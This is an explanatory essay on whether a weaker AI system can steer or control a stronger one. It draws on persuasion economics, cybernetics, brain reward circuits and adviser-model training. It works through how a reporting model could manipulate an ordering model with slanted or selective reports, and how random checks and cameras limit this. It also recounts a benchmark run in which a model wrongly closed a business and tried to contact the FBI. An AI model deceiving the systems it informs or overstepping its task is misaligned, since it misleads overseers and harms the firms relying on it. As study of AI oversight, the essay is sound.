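# Can a less capable AI system control a more capable one?

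## What it means for a weaker system to control a stronger one

A less capable AI system may advise a more capable one, check its work or supply the information it acts on. Whether the weaker system can control the stronger one matters to AI safety because developers hope to use weaker models to oversee stronger ones, and because they worry that a weak model could mislead a strong one that holds real responsibilities. Economists, control engineers and complexity theorists have all studied versions of the question. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "control" for claims of very different strength.

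A firm might let a strong language model decide how many cartons to order, when, and from which of two suppliers, Arden and Brook. The ordering model gets all its information about warehouse stock, deliveries and prices from a daily report that a weaker, cheaper model writes. Does the reporting model control the firm's purchases?

Suppose a weaker system reports a warehouse's stock to a stronger model that places the orders. The weaker system has no formal control, since the ordering model makes every decision. But if the weaker system reports 40 cartons when the warehouse holds 400, the firm will buy cartons it does not need. Better reasoning by the ordering model may only fit the order more closely to the wrong stock figure.

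*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests a situation close to this one. A language model runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders stock by e-mail, GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a helper model fills the machine and reports what is in it. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model in the test, mistakenly believed its orders had arrived. It sent the helper to stock the missing goods, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee it was still paying. Nobody had planted the false belief, but the run gives some idea of how much a capable buyer's behavior depends on what it believes about deliveries.

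### Weights, context and the capability gap

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for each token (word fragment) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its context, which is all the text the model has before it at that moment. The output y follows a distribution p(y | c, θ), where c is the context and θ the weights. For the ordering model, c holds the firm's standing instructions, the recent reports and the model's own earlier notes and orders. The context need not include the model's whole history. In most of the *Vending-Bench* runs, it included only the last 30,000 tokens.

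A frozen model's weights, θ, do not change while another system interacts with it. Unless that system tampers with the software that runs the model, it can change the model's behaviour only by changing c. Such changes can have a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments when the surrounding software carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar claim for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Software of this kind is far simpler than the model it serves, yet its handling of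 the context accounted for much of the difference in scores.

Scores like these are also what people use to call one system weaker and another stronger, so the ranking is rough from the start. "Weaker" and "stronger" here refer to general capability, meaning performance across many tasks, and the capability gap between two systems is the difference in their measured general capability on a stated scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one such scale from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

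score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope that belongs to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Only differences carry meaning on this scale, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves every predicted score as it was.

They estimate GPT-5's capability at its high setting at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77, a gap of 0.88, or about a year and a half of progress at the rate they measured for the best models. The same capability gap can produce a modest or a large difference in scores, depending on the benchmark's slope. If GPT-4o scores 50% on a benchmark, the formula predicts that GPT-5 will score about 71% if the slope is 1 and about 93% if it is 3.

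A single measure of general capability seems to be meaningful but incomplete. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks and found that one underlying component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. Zhu also held out each of four benchmarks built around professional or multi-step work and predicted its scores from the rest. With linear prediction methods, using several factors gave modestly better predictions than using one general index, but with tree-based methods the general index did better.

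The measured gap between two systems also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the make-up of its Intelligence Index in October, it reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model, one whose developer publishes the weights, had widened from 3 points to 12. When models are close, even their order can change with the test. Late in November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth in the overall table of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes, but Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth in its table for front-end web development. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the Artificial Analysis index too. Asking whether the weaker of these two could control the stronger would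 be nearly meaningless, because the question is clear only when the gap is wide enough for most reasonable measures to agree on which system is stronger.

Even then, the weaker system may be better at the task. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and narrow intelligence as that ability within one domain, such as chess. GPT-4o mini scores lower than GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' scale (1.66 against 1.77), but it finished its *Vending-Bench* runs with a higher average net worth ($582 against $335). Each model had only five runs and results varied widely, so luck may partly explain the reversal. In *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents manage vending operations, four of the five language-model agents did worse than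 a rule-based program for stock control, which could not write any of the daily report. If such a program is better at ordering than the ordering model, we would learn little about general capability from its control over the firm's stock.

### Influence, steering, control and guarantee

The target is the system whose behaviour another system is trying to change. Influence is any change in the target's behaviour that another system causes, whether or not that system chose the change. The miscount of 400 cartons as 40 is an example of influence. If it was a slip, no one planned the firm's surplus stock, and a model that makes such slips at random has a large effect on the firm but no control over it. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) makes the general point that causation and control are different.

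Steering means moving the target's behaviour towards an outcome that the steering system or its trainer has chosen. Suppose someone has trained the reporting model to win business for Brook. If it leaves Brook's late deliveries out of Monday's report, and the ordering model therefore buys from Brook instead of Arden, the reporting model has steered it successfully. By Thursday the ordering model may have inferred from the sales figures that shelves are empty and switched back to Arden.

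Control is steering that succeeds reliably, including when the target has reasons to resist. A single success is poor evidence of control. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) imagines a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. The batter did what he intended, but he would have missed a slightly faster pitch. Shepherd measures an agent's control over an outcome by its success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which it tries for that outcome. If a darts player hits the bullseye with 11 of 100 throws and lands 82 within five inches of it, the player's degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for landing within five inches. The measure depends on how exact the intended outcome is and on which circumstances are in the set.

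Shepherd writes about agents with intentions. A small language model may not have intentions, but an outcome that its trainer chose can stand in for them. A target that can think requires two adjustments. The set has to include weeks in which the ordering model has reason to be suspicious. The success rate also has to be compared with how often the ordering model would pick the same supplier without the recommendation, since a reporting model that recommends the supplier the ordering model would have picked anyway succeeds every time without influencing the choice.

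People can steer a model without fully controlling it, as happened with GPT-3, an early language model. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes how one experimenter asked GPT-3 nonsense questions and got nonsense answers. Another experimenter then added examples of sensible replies to the prompt, which fixed some of the answers, but GPT-3 still answered many other nonsense questions with nonsense.

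The difference between control and occasional success is largely feedback. Song and colleagues define control in the usual engineering sense, as managing a system's behaviour to reach a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop. Dennett gives the example of a remote drone pilot, who depends on current information about the effects of every push on the joystick. A reporting model that receives each day's orders can adjust its next report in the same way. A model that never learns what the firm bought can't make these adjustments, so it has less control over what the firm buys.

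A guarantee is a justified bound on what the target will do, under stated assumptions, in every case the bound covers. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated weeks, many with a suspicious ordering model, slanted reports lead to an order from Brook 990 times, and honest reports would have done so 300 times. The reporting model controls the choice of supplier by any ordinary standard, but it has no guarantee. If all 1,000 orders had gone to Brook, its trainer could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, but only for weeks drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. Weeks with a third supplier or a newer ordering model would fall outside the test.

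A very weak system can provide a guarantee about a very strong one. For example, a short program can reject any order above 500 cartons. If every order must pass through the program and the ordering model cannot alter it, no accepted order will exceed 500 cartons, however capable the model becomes. The guarantee covers only the size of each order. The program does not restrict the choice of supplier, and ten accepted orders can still add up to 5,000 cartons.

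### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these terms settles whether the reporting model behaves honestly. It might steer the firm towards Arden by setting out both suppliers' delivery records in full. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) would call that rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the target free to weigh them. Manipulation works through false or selective information, or a weakness in the target's judgment, rather than good reasons. Leaving out Brook's late deliveries is manipulation even if every sentence in the report is true.

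For Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation involves deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason. Kenton and colleagues do not require intent in their definition for language agents. They count an agent's communication as manipulative if the human's response benefits the agent and results from the agent bypassing the human's deliberation, inducing a faulty mental state, or putting the human under pressure. The benefit can simply be a higher score on the agent's training objective. This also separates deception from error, because a false report counts as a mistake if it does not benefit the model that made it.

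Their definition is broad, as they admit, and even covers a joke that makes someone briefly believe something false. It also concerns human readers, so a phrase such as "faulty mental state" applies only loosely to a language model. The nearest equivalent is a false premise that the model then relies on. But the definition has a practical advantage for weak systems, because a small model's trainer can usually look up what the model was rewarded for, while it may be impossible to establish what the model intends.

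In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Advantages other than intelligence

Economists have long studied organisations in which the person with the right to decide is not the one who effectively decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior learns the facts about the available projects with probability E, and her subordinate learns them with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, with α between 0 and 1. She accepts, because she might do worse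 by choosing blind. Before the cost of her own inquiries, her expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate has real authority when he knows the facts and the superior does not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the superior's chance of learning the facts and e is the subordinate's. If the superior is an ordering model that relies entirely on a reporting model's reports, E = 0, and a reporting model that knows the facts nine times in ten will have its proposal prevail nine times in ten. If the ordering model can find out the facts for itself in half of all cases, the figure drops to 45%. The calculation does not include either party's capability. It does require α to be above zero, meaning that the two parties' interests overlap to some degree, because a superior who expected the proposals to harm her would do better to reject them. Real authority is therefore weaker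 than control, which has to work even when the target has good reason to refuse.

Information is one of several advantages that a party of lower general capability may hold:

- A system that chooses the target's inputs decides which facts enter its reasoning at all.
- Private information, such as the true warehouse count, is something the ordering model cannot recover just by thinking harder.
- Secret randomness lets an overseer inspect orders that the ordering model could not have predicted, and it also helps weak verifiers to check proofs from much more powerful provers.
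- With many attempts a weaker system can fail repeatedly and keep what works, which is also how developers train small advisers to move a larger model.
- The ability to reset the other party wipes out whatever it had learned from earlier rounds, while the weaker system keeps its own records.
- Authority over training lets a weaker party shape the stronger system's weights, and so its behaviour in contexts that nobody has written yet.

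At first, the reporting model chooses the ordering model's inputs and has information that the ordering model lacks. It would lose much of both advantages if the firm gave the ordering model a camera in the warehouse. The firm normally controls random inspections, resets and training, and it can give these powers to a weak overseer as easily as to a strong one.

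## Why choosing the inputs can make up for lower intelligence

The reporting model in the warehouse plans purchases less well than the ordering model, but it writes most of what the ordering model reads. Kamenica (2019), in a review of economists' work on persuasion, lists three broad ways to influence what someone does: change the incentives, make the action easier, or supply information. The reporting model has only the third. The argument that this can be enough has three premises:

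1. A frozen model's context fixes its behaviour, apart from chance.
2. Whoever writes the context selects among behaviours the model already has.
3. Selecting a behaviour requires predicting the model's response, which is different from being able to produce it.

If all three steps hold, a weaker system that predicts a stronger one's behavior well enough can steer it by writing its context. None of the steps obviously fails when the target is more intelligent.

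### Who writes the context

The first premise holds however capable the model is, because with the weights θ fixed, its output can vary only with the context c and the random draw of each token.

The trouble is that the reporting model rarely writes all of c. If r is the report and o is everything else in the context, such as e-mails from suppliers, the chance that the report leads to an order from Brook is

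P(Brook | r) = Σ P(o) · p(Brook | r, o, θ),

where the sum runs over all the other material that the ordering model might have before it. Suppose a slanted report leads to an order from Brook 95% of the time when nothing contradicts it, and 20% of the time when a picture from the warehouse camera does. If the camera works on 40% of days, the reporting model succeeds 65% of the time overall. If the camera works every day, the figure is 20%. The context still fixes the ordering model's behaviour, but the reporting model no longer writes the part that matters most.

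Intelligence matters again when a model has tools, because the model then chooses some of its own inputs, and a more capable model will probably choose better ones. It might ask Arden for its delivery records, or notice that last week's sales are impossible if the stock count is right.

The context can also contain evidence of past deception. Suppose the ordering model compares one report in five, picked at random, with the shelves. Any slanted report it doesn't check succeeds, but once it catches one, it permanently ignores the reporting model. On average, four slanted reports will succeed before it catches one. If the firm clears the ordering model's context after every order, catching a slanted report doesn't affect later orders, and four in five slanted reports keep succeeding. Whether real models notice such deception is an empirical question.

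The second premise is true by definition if a "behaviour the model already has" means anything that some text could make it do. A more useful question is what the model would do in response to the texts this weaker system can write. If the ordering model buys from Brook 30% of the time after the least favourable report and 35% of the time after the most favourable, the reporting model can change that rate by at most five percentage points, however well it writes. Developers can try to train a model to narrow this range for the choices they care about. The ordering model's ability also limits what reports can achieve, because no report will get that model to forecast sales better than it is able to.

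### Predicting a response without being able to produce it

Someone who knows no French can ask a language model for a letter in French and be nearly certain of getting one. A chess beginner who leaves a queen undefended can predict that a strong program will take it, but could not find the moves the program then uses to win. In both cases the weaker party predicts one feature of the response and leaves the rest to the stronger party.

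A more competent target can be easier to control through its inputs because its responses are more predictable. A good ordering model buys more cartons when stock is low, so a reporting model can predict that understating the stock will lead to a larger order. A bad ordering model's response would be harder to predict. Experiments with trained advisers show that, with enough attempts, a weaker system can also learn which texts work without reasoning about how the target will respond.

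The third premise is weakest when the target reasons about the system that is trying to steer it. If the ordering model infers that someone may have trained the reporting model to favour Brook, it may discount any praise of Brook. The reporting model then has to predict the discount, and the ordering model may predict that too. A more capable target can presumably carry this reasoning through more steps. It can also act at random, as with the checks on one report in five, so the reporting model can predict how often checks will happen but not when.

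### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), formulated a law of requisite variety. People often take it to mean that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls. If that were right, the reporting model would be very unlikely to succeed in steering a stronger system.

The law is a theorem about counting. A regulator responds to disturbances, and each pair of disturbance and response produces an outcome. Suppose a shop starts each day with 7 cartons on the shelf and sells between 0 and 7. After seeing the day's sales, the manager can order a delivery of 4 cartons or none. She wants to end every day with the same stock.

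| Cartons sold | Stock with no delivery | Stock with a delivery of 4 | Stock if she delivers only after selling 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Her rule cuts eight possible closing stocks to four, and no other rule can do better. Under either response, each of the eight rows gives a different closing stock. The same closing stock can therefore result from at most two rows, one under each response, so the eight rows must produce at least four different closing stocks. In general, if each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, using R responses against D disturbances leaves at least D/R different outcomes. A manager who could call for any delivery from 0 to 7 cartons would have eight responses and could end every day with exactly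 7.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a logarithmic version:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V is variety measured in logarithms, and E is the variable the regulator is trying to hold steady. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather. With no buffering, sales have 3 bits of variety and the manager's responses have 1 bit, so the closing stock has at least 2 bits.

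A regulator with enough responses must still be able to tell which one to use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* states that a regulator can choose appropriate responses only as far as its information allows. If the manager had to decide on the delivery before seeing the day's sales, either choice would leave all eight closing stocks possible.

The law compares the number of responses with the number of disturbances that matter for one variable, regardless of intelligence. The result can be very different for another variable. If the manager only wants at least 4 cartons on the shelf at closing time, her two responses are enough every day. Many disturbances now lead to the same outcome, so the assumption behind D/R no longer holds and the limit doesn't apply.

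The same goes for the reporting model. The ordering model can write an endless variety of texts, but the reporting model may only need to control the ordering model's choice of supplier. Perhaps the ordering model leans towards Arden for one of three reasons on any given day: a lower price, a faster delivery, or a complaint about Brook. If each reason takes a different report to overcome, the reporting model needs three kinds of report and a way to tell which one to use each day. It does not need to be good at planning purchases. The program that rejects orders above 500 cartons needs only one response, because rejection works against every oversized order.

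But the law still limits weak systems. If the ordering model can raise eight objections to Brook and each needs its own answer, a reporting model with two answers will fail on most of them. A stronger ordering model may well think of more objections. A weaker system that tried to control every word the ordering model wrote would need an enormous range of reports, as well as information about the ordering model that it probably couldn't get.

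### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to set a stricter requirement. If the reporting model has to be a model of the ordering model, a large capability gap between them looks like a serious obstacle.

Their theorem concerns a system with possible states S, a regulator with possible responses R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

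H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy follows a mapping h from S to R, meaning a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose the shop manager tosses a coin whenever she sells 2 cartons, and so ends the day with either 5 or 9 cartons. Over the year, one of these closing stocks will usually be more common than the other. If she shifts some probability from the rarer one to the more common one, the distribution becomes more uneven and its entropy falls. (If they are equally common, a shift either way has this effect.) Her coin-tossing rule therefore wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses used in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so the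 manager can keep just one response per state without any loss.

That is much less than the title suggests. "Deliver 4 cartons after selling 4 or more" counts as a model of the shop's sales in this sense, even though it doesn't represent customers or predict anything. A rule that gives the same response in every state is a mapping too. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

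Their measure of success, low outcome entropy, is also odd for most purposes. A shop whose shelf is empty every evening has an outcome entropy of zero, which counts as perfect success. They also discuss requiring the regulator to keep outcomes within a set of good ones, but the proof uses entropy. It also assumes that the frequencies of the system's states are stable or change slowly. An ordering model that starts to rely less on its reports could change those frequencies overnight.

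Conant and Ashby nevertheless conclude that a brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof does not establish this if "model" means an internal representation that the brain can use to predict and plan. Applied to the reporting model, the theorem requires roughly what the third premise already did, which is that the reporting model have a correct rule connecting the reports it could write to the states of the ordering model that matter. The rule can be very coarse, and the theorem does not require a replica of the stronger system.

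### Persuading a judge who knows how the evidence arose

The discussion so far has relied on guesses about how the target reasons. Economists have worked out what a sender of information can achieve when the target reasons perfectly, and they find that the sender can still achieve a fair amount.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally. She therefore convicts when the probability of guilt is above 50% and, by assumption, when it is exactly 50%, where she is indifferent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the result in full. The judge knows which investigation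 he chose.

Without evidence, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and gives the same result for an innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees "guilty", the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, or exactly 50%, so she convicts. When she sees "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

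The prosecutor can't get a higher conviction rate than this, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. Here she ends up thinking guilt is 50% likely in six cases out of ten and 0% likely in the other four, which averages 30%. If she convicts at a threshold t above 30%, the highest conviction rate he can get is 0.3/t. A judge who required 90% certainty would therefore convict at most a third of defendants.

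In this example, more intelligence on either side wouldn't change the conviction rate. The judge already reasons perfectly, so a cleverer judge with the same information and aims would also convict 60% of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any of the other standard kinds of communication game, including those in which he can lie. So no prosecutor, however clever, could get more than 60% convicted if he can influence this judge only through information and she understands how that information arises.

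The prosecutor does have to know how sure of guilt the judge must be before she convicts. Robertson studies a judge who feels losses more keenly than gains, and finds that the prosecutor can benefit even when she is extremely loss-averse, but only if he does not underestimate her loss aversion. A small error can leave him with no convictions. If she convicts at 60% and he has designed his investigation for 50%, a "guilty" result never persuades her. The correct design would have got him 50 convictions out of 100. If he is unsure of her threshold, he might design for 75% and accept 40 convictions.

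Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor fully controlling which evidence comes to light, and they note that an unexpected witness would upset it. If a witness could clear half of the innocent defendants, 15 of the 30 innocent people with the result "guilty" would go free, and convictions would fall from 60 to 45.

But if the prosecutor expects the witness, he can loosen his investigation so that it returns "guilty" for 60 of the 70 innocent defendants. The witness clears 30 of them, which leaves 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants whom the judge can't tell apart. She convicts all 60, as before. A witness who could clear nine in ten innocent defendants would prevent this, because at most 7 would remain and the judge could convict at most 37 people. A camera in the warehouse might therefore protect the firm less than it appears to, if the reporting model has information about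 what the camera doesn't record.

### When the judge does not know the rule

With no evidence, the judge in this example acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the 70 innocent ones, which is also 70 cases. The evidence doesn't leave her worse off, because she would follow it only if she expected to do at least as well as by acquitting everyone. She gains nothing from it either, because the prosecutor gives her just enough information to make her willing to convict.

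"No worse off" refers only to the judge's own count of right and wrong decisions. *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?*, by Lauwers and Van Cayseele, points out that the scheme harms innocent defendants, who are not a party in the model. Thirty of them go to prison but would have gone free if the judge had seen no evidence. An ordering model could likewise do as well as ever by its own measure while Arden lost business it deserved.

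The judge's protection depends on her knowing how the prosecutor produces evidence. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, defines a rational target as one who understands the speaker's strategy and then updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the judge believes that 3/7 of innocent defendants get the result "guilty", when the true share is 5/7. Of 100 defendants, she convicts 80, 50 of them innocent, and is right about only 50. If she takes every "guilty" result at face value and the prosecutor produces one for every defendant, she convicts all 100 and is right about 30. With no evidence, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about 70. Her skill in reasoning does not help, because she is applying Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption.

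In an intermediate case, the judge knows that some reports are false but not which ones. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues an official report to a firm, but with some probability a political leader has dictated the message, and the firm can't tell. In the courtroom, suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor sometimes overrides the investigation and reports "guilty" regardless. If he does so in more than three cases in seven, then even an otherwise perfect investigation leaves more than 30 innocent defendants among those reported guilty. The judge then does best to acquit everyone, so the prosecutor gets no convictions. A sender loses all influence if the target knows it is unreliable enough, which is some reason to tell ordering models how often reports turn out to be wrong.

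A judge who doesn't know the rule can sometimes work out that she has it wrong. Suppose she knows that about 30 in every 100 defendants are guilty. If she assumes "guilty" results are always correct, she should expect about 30 of them in 100 cases, and seeing 60 gives her good reason to doubt them. But she has to remember the earlier cases to notice this, and a language model whose context contains only today's report can't.

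Real targets also lack the complete list of possibilities that the theory assumes. In a LessWrong forum discussion also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist suggested applying the theory to persuasive AI, and one objection was that defining the set of possible world states would be practically impossible in most cases. An ordering model does not have a complete list of the ways a report could be slanted, with a probability for each. The 60% ceiling and the judge's protection should therefore be read as what an ideal target could secure. A real target may do worse, and the reporting model, unlike the prosecutor, can make up the stock count.

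### Simple circuits in a capable brain

In the human brain, a simple system may steer a more capable one. Byrnes, in *Inner alignment in the brain*, roughly divides the brain into a neocortex that runs an "amazingly capable" algorithm for learning and planning, and older structures beneath it that, among other things, calculate rewards and send them to the neocortex to direct it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a similar division. It compares the cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or produce language, and describes the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, as a relatively static set of rules that evolved early in our species' history.

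Hunger is an example. When the body's energy stores run low, circuits in the hypothalamus detect this and make food rewarding. These circuits contain no information about money, restaurants or supermarkets, but the cortex learns about all three, and a hungry person may earn a wage and cross a city to get dinner. This fits the third premise, since the circuits don't have to be able to produce the plan. It also fits the law of requisite variety, because the circuits regulate a few bodily variables and leave nearly everything else unregulated.

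One objection is that people often defeat these drives. They diet, fast for religious reasons and go on hunger strikes, sometimes until they die. They also use contraception, which satisfies a sexual drive while preventing the reproduction that led evolution to favor it.

The brain's reward circuits still make sex rewarding, but once people understood how reproduction works, they could use contraception, and the reward no longer led reliably to children. A weaker system that steers a stronger one through a proxy has the same problem whenever the stronger system finds a way to get the proxy without producing the intended outcome.

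The old brain circuits seem to steer people strongly on average but control few particular outcomes. A defender of Byrnes's picture could argue that dieters and hunger strikers are following other drives from the same circuits, such as a desire for status or a sense of loyalty. That may be right, but if every possible action counts as obeying some drive, the claim that these circuits are in control no longer predicts what anyone will do.

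The brain also differs from the warehouse in that rewards change the cortex itself, as training changes a model's weights. The older circuits therefore do more than choose the inputs to a frozen system. The example better supports the idea that a simple system can steer a capable one if it controls the capable one's training. This is still a simplification because, as Byrnes notes, reward is not the only signal that goes up to the neocortex, and information also flows back down.

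The older circuits also get some of their information without relying on the cortex, an advantage the ordering model's overseers may lack. The brainstem receives visual signals directly from the eyes, and the hypothalamus monitors the blood. A person cannot end hunger just by deciding to believe they have eaten. But they can take a drug that suppresses appetite. By doing so, the more capable system changes the circuits that were steering it.

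## How a small model learns to steer a larger one

Simple circuits in the brain seem to steer a capable cortex partly by changing it through rewards. A trainer can also leave the stronger system unchanged and train the weaker one until its text has the intended effect. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this with pairs of language models in *How to Train Your Advisor*. A small model, called an Advisor Model, writes advice for a larger model that the researchers can use only as a paid service, without seeing or changing its weights.

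### Training an adviser by trial and error

Training repeats four steps:

1. The adviser reads a task and writes some advice.
2. Software puts the advice into the target's context, and the target answers.
3. A program, or another language model acting as a judge, scores the answer.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the adviser's weights so that advice that led to high scores becomes more likely. The target's weights stay as they were.

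The adviser learns from scores alone, without examples of good advice. In one experiment, the target wrote reviews for named users, each with a preferred length that appeared nowhere in the prompt. One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the adviser recommended writing 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*, covering its themes and historical context. After training, it recommended eight to ten words.

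The adviser in that experiment was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weights model with about 7 billion weights, and the target was GPT-4o mini. Advisers with 3 billion and 8 billion weights also worked on a translation task. Asawa and colleagues chose stronger models for a tax task, so those results may be less informative about what a very small adviser can do.

### How the algorithm decides which advice was good

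The algorithm in step 4 is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematical model. The adviser writes several pieces of advice for the same task, and GRPO compares their scores with each other. If piece i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the form of reinforcement learning used for questions with a right answer, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

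Suppose the adviser writes five pieces of advice about one tax return, and only one leads the target to the correct figure. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The successful advice has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each of the others has (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the successful advice more likely and those of the other four less likely. If four of the five had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of 0.5 and the one failure would have had −2.

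GRPO also limits how far one round of training can change the adviser. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the adviser wrote it, and ignores any benefit from moving this ratio beyond a set range. With a limit of 0.2, making a token in the successful advice more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit.

If all five pieces of advice succeed, or all five fail, every reward equals the mean and the adviser learns nothing from that tax return. An adviser therefore can't learn to produce an outcome that none of its advice produces. In a coding task, Asawa and colleagues dealt with this by removing every training problem that the target had failed in all five unaided attempts, which left 56 of the 100 problems.

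*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always or almost never gets right. One success in ten attempts has an advantage of 3, compared with 2 for one success in five. The extra weight on rare successes helps a trainer who wants an unusual outcome, but lucky successes get it as well as deserved ones.

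Luck affects which advice scores higher because the target's answers vary. Suppose one piece of advice leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the target answers once with each. In 30% of such comparisons only the better advice succeeds, and in 20% only the worse advice does. So when the scores differ, the worse advice scores higher two times in five. Averaging several answers for each piece of advice would reduce the noise, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive.

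Training the advisers relied on many attempts. With 200 tasks, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per task on each pass, the target model has to produce 32,000 answers. The researchers estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, so they trained the advisers with cheaper targets and then paired the advisers with more capable models.

### Taxes, translation and code

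| Task | Target | Did the adviser train with it? | Target alone | With the trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns (correct answers) | GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Tax returns (correct answers) | GPT-5.2 | No | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation (similarity score) | GPT-4o mini | Yes | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Translation (similarity score) | GPT-5 | No | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Fixing code (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 19.1 | 14.4 |
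| Fixing code (average steps) | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31.7 | 26.3 |

In the tax task, the target receives a person's financial details and the full filing instructions, and works out the tax owed or the refund. It makes a first attempt, the adviser comments, and the target revises its answer. When GPT-4.1 mini was the target, its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% with an untrained adviser. The adviser influenced the target but didn't steer it, since nobody had chosen the drop. Some of the drop may have come from the request to revise and not from the advice.

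Training the adviser raised the figure from 52.0% to 76.8%. The 24.8-point gain is the best measure of what the adviser learned, because the target revised its answer with both the untrained and the trained adviser. The test used only 25 tax returns from the easiest level of the benchmark, so the estimate is rough.

The same adviser removed more than half of GPT-5.2's errors, although GPT-5.2 might have corrected some of them on a second attempt without advice. An earlier version of the experiment used GPT-5, which scored 31.2% alone and 53.6% with the adviser. Asawa and colleagues could not explain why GPT-5 did worse alone than GPT-4.1 mini.

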